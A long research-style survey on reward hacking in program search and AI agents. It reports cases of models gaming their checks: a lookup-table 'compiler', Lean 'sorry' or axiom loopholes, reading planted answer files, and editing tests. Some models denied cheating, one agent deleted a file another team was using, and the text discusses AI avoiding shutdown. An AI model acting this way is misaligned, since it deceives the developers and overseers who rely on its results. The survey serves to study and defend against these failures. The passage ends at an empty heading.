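On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but they don't match the study's main measure, which ended above 59% in every version of the agent. Some of the growth was expected, because a task couldn't count as hacked until it showed a visible gain. Longer searches accumulated gains that were visible but not real, but the figures don't show that real improvements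 later turned into false ones.

The study also tested a form of self-critique in which, at certain steps, the model reviewed its search history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. Any warning went into later prompts. The table gives the share of results that counted as reward hacking.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
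| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% do not. Reviewing every improvement had the largest benefit on KernelBench and did the most harm on ALE-Bench, so a review schedule tuned on one set of tasks may not work on another.

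### A compiler that looked up the answers

Zhao and colleagues then built larger tasks, from a small parser to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests check the same features in combination. In one task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output.

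This program, a lookup table, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search replaced the compiler with the lookup table, an exploit, because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare in the programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. That kind of failure can occur without selecting programs by score. With Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out results was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies, one of which returned the last version it produced, whatever its score. Under that strategy, the gap must come largely from what the agent writes when it works towards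 visible tests.

Adding tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. Even a thorough suite can leave out a whole requirement. Another C compiler, built by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision, passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs but only 83.3% of SpecBench's held-out tests. It failed mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test for this.

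### Selecting on hidden scores

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that reward hacking became less common during one search. Their system rewrote a research agent's code 99 times over eight days. It kept a rewrite only if the agent's solutions then scored higher on data the agent couldn't see while working, which left seven rewrites.

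The team then measured reward hacking on GPU kernel tasks that had not been used for selection. The original agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, an agent from the middle of the run in 39% and the final one in 32%. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, also hacked in 39%. The fall from the first agent to the last is nine cases in a single line of agents, so part of it could be chance. There was also no matching run that selected on visible scores. Still, a fall would be expected if hidden scores favour solutions that generalise.

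Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which changes were responsible. One candidate is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that hidden data will decide the model's score. The final agent also patched a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one did. The repair was harmless, but it showed that the search could alter code that helped to score it, which most designers would want to prevent.

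### AlphaEvolve and the mathematicians' checking code

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve ran into similar problems without setting out to study them. Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors, wrote in a November 2025 blog post (reproduced at *math discovery at scale*) that the system was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. Some of its answers were degenerate, and others passed because the checker was too lenient with approximate solutions.

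Tao's example is a search for a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at exactly the same distance from it. The team's first checker treated distances as equal if they were close enough, which left a loophole. For example, each corner of a triangle could be replaced with four vertices a trillionth of a unit apart. The four vertices at one corner would then be almost equally distant from any vertex at another, so a checker with a tolerance of a billionth would accept them.

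Exact arithmetic closes this loophole because it requires the distances to be equal. If the search can supply only approximate coordinates, the checker can instead require all vertices to be much further apart than the tolerance. This prevents the clustering trick, but a polygon that passes still needs a proof that an exact version exists.

Georgiev and colleagues also mention that evaluation was weak when it relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. They found that some searches drifted towards trivial solutions that met the checker's criteria.

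### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Outside users found that some of the results were invalid. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

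Gallego's held-out configurations might not have caught this. They detect kernels that work only on the measured settings, but a kernel that bypasses the correctness check can do so on every setting. Catching it requires a second checker without the same flaw, or people who run the program themselves.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every logical step, so an almost correct result is much less likely to pass. Georgiev and colleagues used one to confirm a construction that AlphaEvolve had found in three dimensions. The proofs for four dimensions were too difficult for their automated prover, so they checked those by hand.

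A search that uses a proof checker can still accept a file that doesn't prove the intended theorem. Lean lets an author fill a missing step with the placeholder "sorry", which produces only a warning, and also lets an author add new axioms. If the score depends only on whether a file compiles, a search could leave out the hard step or assume the conclusion as an axiom. Gallego's computer-checked version of the theory above excludes the placeholder and includes an audit of the axioms. Neither precaution helps if the formal statement differs from the intended theorem, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

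### Google's advice and held-out tests

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, covers three risks. The first is that when the score is a weighted sum, the search may raise one part and neglect the others, and Google suggests lowering that part's weight. The second is that the penalty for breaking a constraint may be too small. Google recommends raising it substantially and, if that fails, telling the model that solutions which break the constraint are invalid. The third is a flaw in the evaluator itself, for which Google recommends using fixed random seeds and checking the winning solutions on held-out data.

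The page also suggests some routine precautions:

- scan programs for forbidden functions;
- confirm that the protected code hasn't changed;
- run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs;
- treat a suspiciously fast run as a sign of stored answers;
- keep the scoring code where the model can't see it.

Gallego's sumcheck kernel would probably have passed all of these, because it did real work, gave consistent outputs and needed no forbidden functions. Of Google's suggestions, only the held-out check would clearly have exposed it. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but they also give the search the same test inputs every round, so the final check should use new inputs.

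How well a held-out test works depends on what it varies. A model can write code for every entry on a short public list, such as the moduli in cryptographic standards, without seeing the test, but it can't usefully guess among 100,000 possible sizes. Two of Gallego's held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed selective tuning because the models had tuned for powers of two. The test also has to measure whatever the search was improving. Eight of the nine selectively tuned kernels gave correct output on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original, so a correctness check alone would have passed them.

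In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found held-out tests less useful. On their coding benchmark, a language model judge was very good at detecting unambiguous reward hacking, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Their agents could hard-code the answers to tests or edit the test files, and both are visible in the code. Opus's overloaded subroutine would be much harder for a judge to detect because it looked like a normal optimisation, so the two methods are best used together.

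A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer looks at the result and changes the search, the next program receives some information about the test, which Gallego's formula counts as feedback. Srikanth and colleagues used their hidden scores to choose among rewrites, so they needed four other benchmarks to check whether the gains generalized.

### Why reports can't give rates

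In both the experiments and the reports, ordinary searches found gaps in their tests without being told to look for them. The tolerance in the polygon checker and the untested values of d in the sumcheck task each let a program score well without doing what the designers wanted. The reports add evidence that this happens in real projects, where people wanted valid results and had strong reasons to write good checks.

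These reports can't show how often exploits happen. Tao's post describes exploits but doesn't count the runs that produced them, and the team changed its checking code as problems came up. An exploit that nobody notices gets recorded as a success, as some of Sakana AI's kernels were at first. Failures also tend to go unpublished. In *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Tao said that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in mathematics.

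Georgiev and colleagues avoided part of this bias by reporting on all 67 problems they tried. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. These figures cover only the final results, not how often exploits occurred along the way.

The controlled studies give rates, but only for whole searches. A figure such as Gallego's 30% combines how often the model proposed a shortcut with how strongly the loop selected for it. To separate the two, someone would have to count the shortcuts among all the proposals, including rejected ones, and compare them with what the model writes in a single attempt without scores. The first count is possible because Gallego has released every candidate from the runs.

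## How often models propose rule-breaking solutions unaided

Several benchmarks measure how often a model cheats in a single run, with no outside procedure choosing among its answers. Search can make cheating far more common if it is rare. It has little room to increase the rate when a model already cheats in 30% of runs, since ten draws then contain at least one case 97% of the time. Recent measurements range from zero to more than 60%, depending on the model, task and instructions.

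### Answers left within reach

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested agents on 89 command-line tasks. In each task they planted an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests. A monitoring program recorded any access to those files, so nobody had to judge whether an agent had cheated. Five agents attempted every task once under each of five instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

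| Instruction added to the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid an unspecified vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid an unspecified information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
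| Don't read the contents of the admin folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The first row probably overstates how often agents broke rules. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as a sign that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for, so an agent that read them broke no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

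The last two rows show how often each agent disobeyed an explicit rule, and every agent except Gemini stayed below 5%. Some of the remaining cases depended on how the rule was worded. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the solution file, reasoning that the rule prohibited only reading it.

Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, because a designer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole nobody has found yet. The rates in that row range from 12% to 60%. Gemini's rate is higher in the second row than in the first, but the difference could be chance because it had fewer than 90 runs in each.

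The monitor misses any cheating that doesn't touch the planted files, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. But it also counts agents that open a file by accident or don't use it, which inflates the rates.

Agents cheated more on harder tasks, which would widen the gap between easy and hard tasks in the earlier best-of-n comparison.

### Different tests, different rates

Four of the same models were also tested on ImpossibleBench and *EvilGenie*. ImpossibleBench gives agents tests that contradict the instructions, so only a program written to game the tests can pass. The four models cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of *EvilGenie* tasks. Among them, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. According to Forkast, the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had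 tested before, yet that model never opened the planted files once the instructions forbade it. A developer therefore can't apply the base rate from one benchmark to another kind of task.

The original *EvilGenie* results from November 2025 vary almost as much within a single benchmark. On 145 programming problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini CLI each hard-coded answers or altered the tests in 0.7% of solutions, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so in 2.1%. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, the rates were between 22% and 44%. The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. Claude Code often wrote partial solutions, such as a program that solved small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, and counting those would raise its rate on the sound problems from 2.1% to 22.8%.

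A selection rule is likely to return a cheating program only if the program scores well, and many don't. Claude Code hard-coded answers on three of the sound problems, but only one of those programs passed the visible tests, while 63 honest attempts also passed. On the nine faulty problems, only two of its programs passed, and both were hard-coded. Choosing at random among passing programs would therefore rarely return a hard-coded one on the sound problems but would always do so on the faulty ones.

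NIST, the US standards agency, counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whether or not the instructions forbade it. In its review of 40 tasks from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 had found the answer online, one in which o3 had, and none for the other models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) calculates that these cases make up 0.3% of the logs, and reports far more cheating in an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The rate was 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. For four models, a warning increased cheating. The audit may have found more cheating than NIST did because it tested different models or examined the logs more closely.

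With the ordinary prompt, 41.5% of runs passed, but only 26.1% passed without cheating. About 15% of runs therefore passed by cheating, which is roughly half the overall cheating rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five would not admit to cheating, so asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check.

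### The newest models

Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (TechRadar, 6 December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives the scores for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

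| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Some of the violations resemble broken safety rules more closely than a program that passes thin tests does. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file that another team was still using.

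GPT-6.2 Astra's average cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that it cheats at that rate in every scenario. A pool of 100 runs would then have a 55% chance of containing at least one cheating run, which is not far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate in a single run. The cheating could also all come from one scenario with a 20% rate, in which case only that scenario's pools would be affected.

Models may also score low partly because they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI notes this limitation in its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's Sol model.

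### What zero cases in 1,000 runs allows

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. A model that never cheats in a test could still have a true rate above zero, but the more runs the test includes, the lower that rate is likely to be.

The 0.3% that 1,000 clean samples allowed in the best-of-n theory is the upper limit at 95% confidence. It is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no violation, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, falls to 5%:

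p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If a model proposes no rule-breaking solutions in N runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 such runs, the limit is about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 runs can't establish that.

At a base rate of 0.3%, a pool of 100 draws contains at least one violation 26% of the time. If the scorer scores violations highest, best-of-100 would also return one 26% of the time.

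| Clean runs in the test | Highest base rate at 95% confidence | Chance of a violation among 100 draws at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 3.3% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

The first row shows GPT-5.6 Sol's result when the instructions forbade reading the admin folder. Keeping the value in the last column at 1% requires about 300 runs without rule-breaking for each draw in the planned pool, or 30,000 runs for a pool of 100 draws. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs, so 30,000 runs at the same price would cost roughly $34,000.

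These limits assume that the test detects every violation. If it detects only half, finding none in 1,000 samples is consistent with a base rate as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a pool of 100 samples would contain at least one violation 45% of the time.

### Forecasting rates too low to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates small rates from probabilities instead of counting cases. A model may refuse a request in every trial and still have a small chance of complying. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, a single pass through the model gives this probability, however small.

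The method extrapolates from the worst prompts in a test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller fraction, such as one prompt in 100,000.

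The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Repeating that reduction gives a forecast of about 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000. A pool of 100 answers to that last prompt would contain the behaviour 81% of the time, even though no prompt in a test of 1,000 had a probability above one in 10,000.

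Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, had an average error of a factor of about 250. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

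They also forecast how likely a model would be to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst of many system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

Because the line is based on ten prompts, chance differences in the test set can change the forecast a lot. If the highest probability in the example had been 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. The method can also fail if the test set is too small to reach the extreme cases, or if people later use the model differently. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000.

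Cheating by agents is harder to forecast this way. It can take many forms over a long series of actions, so testers can't compute its probability from a single text and have to estimate it for each task from repeated runs. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on short answers, with 100 or 500 samples per prompt, and their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were right 75% of the time. But an agent that cheats on a task once in 10,000 runs has a 95% chance of not cheating in any of 500 runs, and a measured rate of zero can't be used in the fit.

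### Independent draws and one long run

In the agent benchmarks, one draw is a whole run, during which the agent may try many approaches, test them and change course. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15.9% cheating rate under the vague warning already includes the effect of that search. If a system ran the agent eight times on each task, and the rate were the same for every task, the agent would cheat in at least one of the eight runs on 75% of tasks.

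The best-of-n formula can't convert 15.9% into a rate per attempt or predict the result of a longer run, because attempts within a run affect one another. An agent whose honest attempt fails may become more willing to take a shortcut, and one that has decided to leave some files alone may stick to that decision. If the attempts were independent, twenty of them at 0.86% each would produce the same total.

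The timing of the cheating is evidence of this dependence. In the runs with the vague warning, half of the first accesses to the planted files came in the first quarter of the run. If attempts were independent and had a constant chance of cheating, only about a quarter to a third would have come that early. Agents probably look through the files before starting work, so doubling the length of a run might add much less cheating than doubling the number of runs. That may not hold for exploits that an agent has to discover by trial and error.

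Separate runs are also not independent if agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents, using six models. When the team's shared record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the exposed agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. A base rate from isolated runs would greatly underestimate cheating in such a team, and perhaps also in program search, where later prompts include earlier winning programs.

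The same problem arises in interpreting real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a model evaluation. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many independent samples it took to produce the attack.

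## Arguments over searching against a scorer

A developer whose search keeps returning forbidden proposals can tighten the check that should catch them. Several writers on AI safety think this is the wrong place to start, because the search and the check then work against each other. They want systems that don't look for such proposals at all. Their critics doubt that anyone can build such a system, or that building it would remove the problem.

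### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed that very capable AI should be designed so that it and its human operators never come into conflict. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes this rule in its entry *Non-adversarial principle*. Applied to search, the rule forbids running any computation that looks for ways to hurt people. Such a search wastes computing power even if it finds nothing, much as a toaster would waste electricity if it contained a small refrigerator to cool the toast.

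Suppose designers don't want an AI to use the internet. If they only disconnect it, they are relying on a search for ways to get online to fail. They then have to anticipate every route the search might consider, such as making radio signals by timing memory accesses, but they can only list routes people have already thought of. Under the principle, they should build an AI that wouldn't try to get online even if it had a connection, and still disconnect it as a fallback. Similarly, a nuclear power plant has a containment shell even though its core is not meant to melt down.

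Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures into the three categories in its title. The last column of the table applies them to the date-sorting task.

| Approach | Internet access | Date-sorting task |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | The AI has a connection and uses it well because it wants to | The model leaves out the forbidden library even when nothing checks for it |
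| Limiting | The AI ignores the connection until its programmers approve that domain | The generator can't write calls to outside libraries |
| Opposing | The AI may want to get online, so people disconnect and shield its computers | A filter discards programs that import the library |

Arbital treats opposing a search as the fallback to limiting it. AlphaZero's mask on illegal moves clearly limits the search. A mask on import statements is a less clear case, because a program might load the library some other way, and the mask would then be an obstacle for the search to get around.

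In best-of-n, the risk of an undetected violation depends only on n and on the product of p, the base rate at which the model proposes violations, and m, the share of violations that the check misses. Reducing p a hundredfold therefore helps exactly as much as reducing m a hundredfold, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer directing to opposing. The case for the principle has to rest on how well people can know p and m. A tester can measure m only on kinds of violation that someone has thought to include. In program search, m can also rise, because rejected programs may show the model what the check detects.

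An experiment could test this principle by running two program searches that start with the same rate of undetected violations. One would pair a proposer that rarely produces violations with a check that misses many of them, and the other would pair a proposer that often produces violations with a check that misses few. The principle predicts that undetected violations will grow faster in the second search. If they grow at the same rate in both, developers might as well work on whichever part is easier to improve.

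### Whether sampling and ranking is such a search

A best-of-n system can break a rule without any part of it intending to. The proposer writes answers without seeing any scores, and the ranking step only sorts them by score. On a narrow reading, a principle about computations that are "trying to hurt us" therefore doesn't apply.

But Arbital's account of search doesn't depend on malice. An AI told to put a strawberry on a plate searches for any strategy that ends with one there. Arbital's criterion for whether to run a search is whether the designers would mind if it succeeded. In the date-sorting task, a search succeeds by finding the highest-scoring program. If the tests don't check imports and the forbidden library makes programs more reliable, that program will break the rule. Gallego's loops for GPU code produced programs that gamed the scorer, although no prompt asked for cheating.

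Arbital also suggests an *omnipotence test*, which an AI fails if it would do harm on suddenly becoming all-powerful and all-knowing. The nearest equivalent for best-of-n is to let n grow without limit. Nearly every real scorer would fail, because it probably badly overrates at least one possible answer. Applied strictly, the test would rule out a best-of-four system that improves everyday answers, even if the exploit appeared in one in a million sampled answers and so in about four of every million requests. The test seems more useful as a warning about larger searches than as a ban on small ones.

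Measuring amplification shows whether a particular system's ranking is searching for violations. It is if amplification climbs above 1 as n grows, whatever the designers intended, but not in any sense that matters if amplification stays at or below 1 even at large n.

Arbital admits a harder problem, which is that searches people want often contain searches they don't want. A capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being shut down, since a machine that is off fetches nothing. Attempts to patch this tend to move the problem elsewhere:

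- An AI that wants a shutdown button to exist may still want nobody to press it.
- An AI that wants the button pressed whenever people want to press it has a reason to change what people want.
- An AI that wants to shut down once somebody presses the button may first build another agent to finish the job.
- An AI that never thinks about the button may be impossible to build, because an accurate model of the world includes the button.

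Arbital therefore calls implementing the principle "a major open problem". Such hidden searches have little opportunity to arise in ranking fifty date-sorting programs, but much more in an agent that plans for hours.

### Turner's case against optimising for a grader

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a more specific argument in a series of posts in 2022. Many safety proposals combine an *actor*, which proposes plans, with a *grader*, which evaluates them. Turner calls an agent a *grader optimiser* if its ultimate aim is to find the plans that the grader rates highest. Suppose that people want diamonds and the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. A grader optimiser aims for a high prediction rather than for diamonds, so it will look for errors that make the grader predict an enormous number, even if the agent's training went exactly as intended.

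Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she made him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, he would gain by doing anything she overrates. He would gain nothing by fooling her if she instead made him care about working hard.

The definition leaves out several things that resemble grader optimisation:

- **Rewards during training.** A developer who rewards an agent for touching a diamond is shaping its behaviour, and the agent need not end up caring about rewards.
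- **Tampering with the grader.** The grader might be Albert Einstein's hypothetical opinion of a plan. Nobody can tamper with that, but an agent could still search for plans that Einstein would overrate.
- **Ordinary choices.** A person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best isn't doing it for the sake of the feeling.

Turner also accepts that a grader is safe if it gives full marks to one plan that people wrote in advance and no marks to any other. The problem arises when people want a plan they couldn't have written themselves, which is the usual reason for running a search.

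Plain best-of-n doesn't fit the definition of grader optimisation if its proposer isn't aiming for a high score. But Turner also objects to choosing the best of all possible plans, whatever the agent's motive, because the grader then has to rate the most misleading plans that exist. Best-of-n chooses from a sample, so how much this problem affects it depends on n and on the proposer. Program search comes closer to grader optimisation, because its prompts include test results and instruct the model to write programs that do better.

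The variety of possible outputs also matters. Turner expects misleading plans to cause little trouble when an agent chooses from a short list of actions, but serious trouble once an action can be three paragraphs of English. He was about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He adds in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that robust grading is unnecessary. Proof checkers are nearly robust graders, but Turner's claim is about plans carried out in the real world, not formal proofs.

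Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly. He describes values as many small influences on decisions, which he calls *shards*, each active in certain situations. Such an agent can think about its own thinking and predict that a search for whatever plan it judges best would turn up plans that fool it. Those plans would yield fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to run that search. It can still make mistakes. One reader suggested that a boy who values hard work might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain. Turner agreed that the boy could make such an error, but replied that he wouldn't be looking for ways to make one.

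Turner suggested producing such an agent by fine-tuning a pretrained model with rewards for collecting diamonds. He also sketched a planning program that starts with an empty plan, samples five changes at a time and accepts a change if a function, `diamondShard`, gives the result a higher value. A commenter objected that this still chooses plans by the output of an evaluating function, and asked what would have to change to make it a grader optimiser. The sketch is built much like program search, so any difference in safety has to come from which changes the agent proposes. Turner expects a reflective agent to avoid proposing plans that would fool it.

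### Where the plans come from

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that the winner's curse affects a system that carries out the best-looking of many plans. Turner argued in his posts that realistic agents avoid the worst of this because they compare only a few plans. Shah replied that choosing among two or three plans does not in itself make an agent safer. The plans aren't random, so one still has to ask how the agent generated them.

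The theory of best-of-n supports Shah on the main point, although a small pool does limit how much selection can amplify rare violations. With three draws, a violation that occurs once in 10,000 samples is selected at most 0.03% of the time. But if violations occur in 30% of samples, roughly the rate at which some agents opened planted answer files, a pool of three contains at least one 66% of the time.

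Turner, like Shah, thinks the source of the plans matters, but he is much more optimistic about getting a good one. In a discussion with the commenter Wei Dai, he said that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work of planning happens in the habits of thought that produce them. He also argued that generating and grading aren't separate parts that a designer can swap at will. Researchers could test Turner's optimism by keeping the scorer fixed and the number of plans at three, and comparing proposers trained in different ways.

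Dai also objected that people act on values rather than on a grader's output, and consider few plans, yet still invent or join cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as that society does, and so encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner first answered that in most such cases someone else is manipulating the victim. When Dai replied that many of these ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, Turner accepted that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had thought, but maintained that stumbling on them is different from seeking them out. It would be useful to measure how often a planner with no adversary adopts a plan that its original values reject, and whether this happens more often with longer planning.

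Dai also worried that an AI which doesn't choose the highest-scoring option would lose out to one that does. Another commenter answered that practical planners face so much uncertainty that taking the maximum would mostly select noise, so they would use something closer to softmax, the rule behind soft best-of-n. Dai doubted that this would help much with a badly flawed goal. If an AI estimates that avoiding shutdown is vastly better than accepting it, it will still avoid shutdown almost every time under softmax. When the gap between the two scores is ten times the softmax temperature, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

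### Whether directly instilled values are safer

Shah's other main objection was that training can instil the wrong values. The mother in Turner's example might end up with a son who values challenges that take hard work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. A developer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones might reward an agent for producing pictures, and the agent would then value the pictures.

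Turner replied that values don't need to be perfect. Someone who loves sweets would still love them after losing one of the many small habits that make up that love. By contrast, a single plan that a grader badly overrates can make it fail completely, because the agent is looking for that plan. Shah answered that the danger is a value that points at the wrong thing, not one with missing pieces, and that by Turner's own account values direct the agent's search. Shah added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit the grader's errors.

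Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in a long exchange with Shah, argued that grader optimisation has more requirements. It needs an actor that actually pursues the grader's ratings and a grader that the actor can't fool with anything it can think of, whereas an agent that values diamonds only needs to have acquired the right value. Shah agreed that grader optimisation requires more but didn't accept that this favoured instilling values. On Shah's view, both designs depend on people being able to evaluate what the model produces, because trainers who can't tell good plans from bad ones will also instil the wrong values. Solving that problem might make either design safe. Shah then asked for a scenario in which a grader optimiser causes a bad outcome that has no counterpart for an agent with instilled values.

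By the end, they disagreed less. Foster agreed that the advantage of direct values wasn't obvious, though they still seemed more promising to him. Shah thought the question was open and said one advantage of a grader is that people don't have to decide in advance exactly what they want. A grader can give higher scores to plans that help people work out whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, whereas a trainer has to choose which one to reward.

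Another commenter made the more practical objection that planning against a score is useful and has no equally powerful substitute known to be safe, so telling developers not to do it won't be enough. Turner answered that he wasn't against planning. He admitted that he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks, and that an agent with bad values could still be deadly. But he claimed that some of the hardest problems, such as making a grader withstand every possible plan, come from a particular design and would disappear if developers abandoned it.

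An experiment could compare the designs directly by training two agents on the same feedback and having one also consult the scorer while planning and aim for its highest rating. A trusted judge that wasn't used to train or guide either agent would then count violations as both were given more time to plan. If Turner is right, the agent that consults the scorer should commit more violations than the other, by a growing margin. Shah's view would gain support if violations rose equally in both, or if the other agent had simply learned the scorer's mistakes. Benchmarks have found cheating in single runs with no outside selection, which is some evidence that training can leave a model with unwanted habits. But this doesn't show which view is right, because an agent that games the tests may have learned to care about passing them.

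### Selection and control

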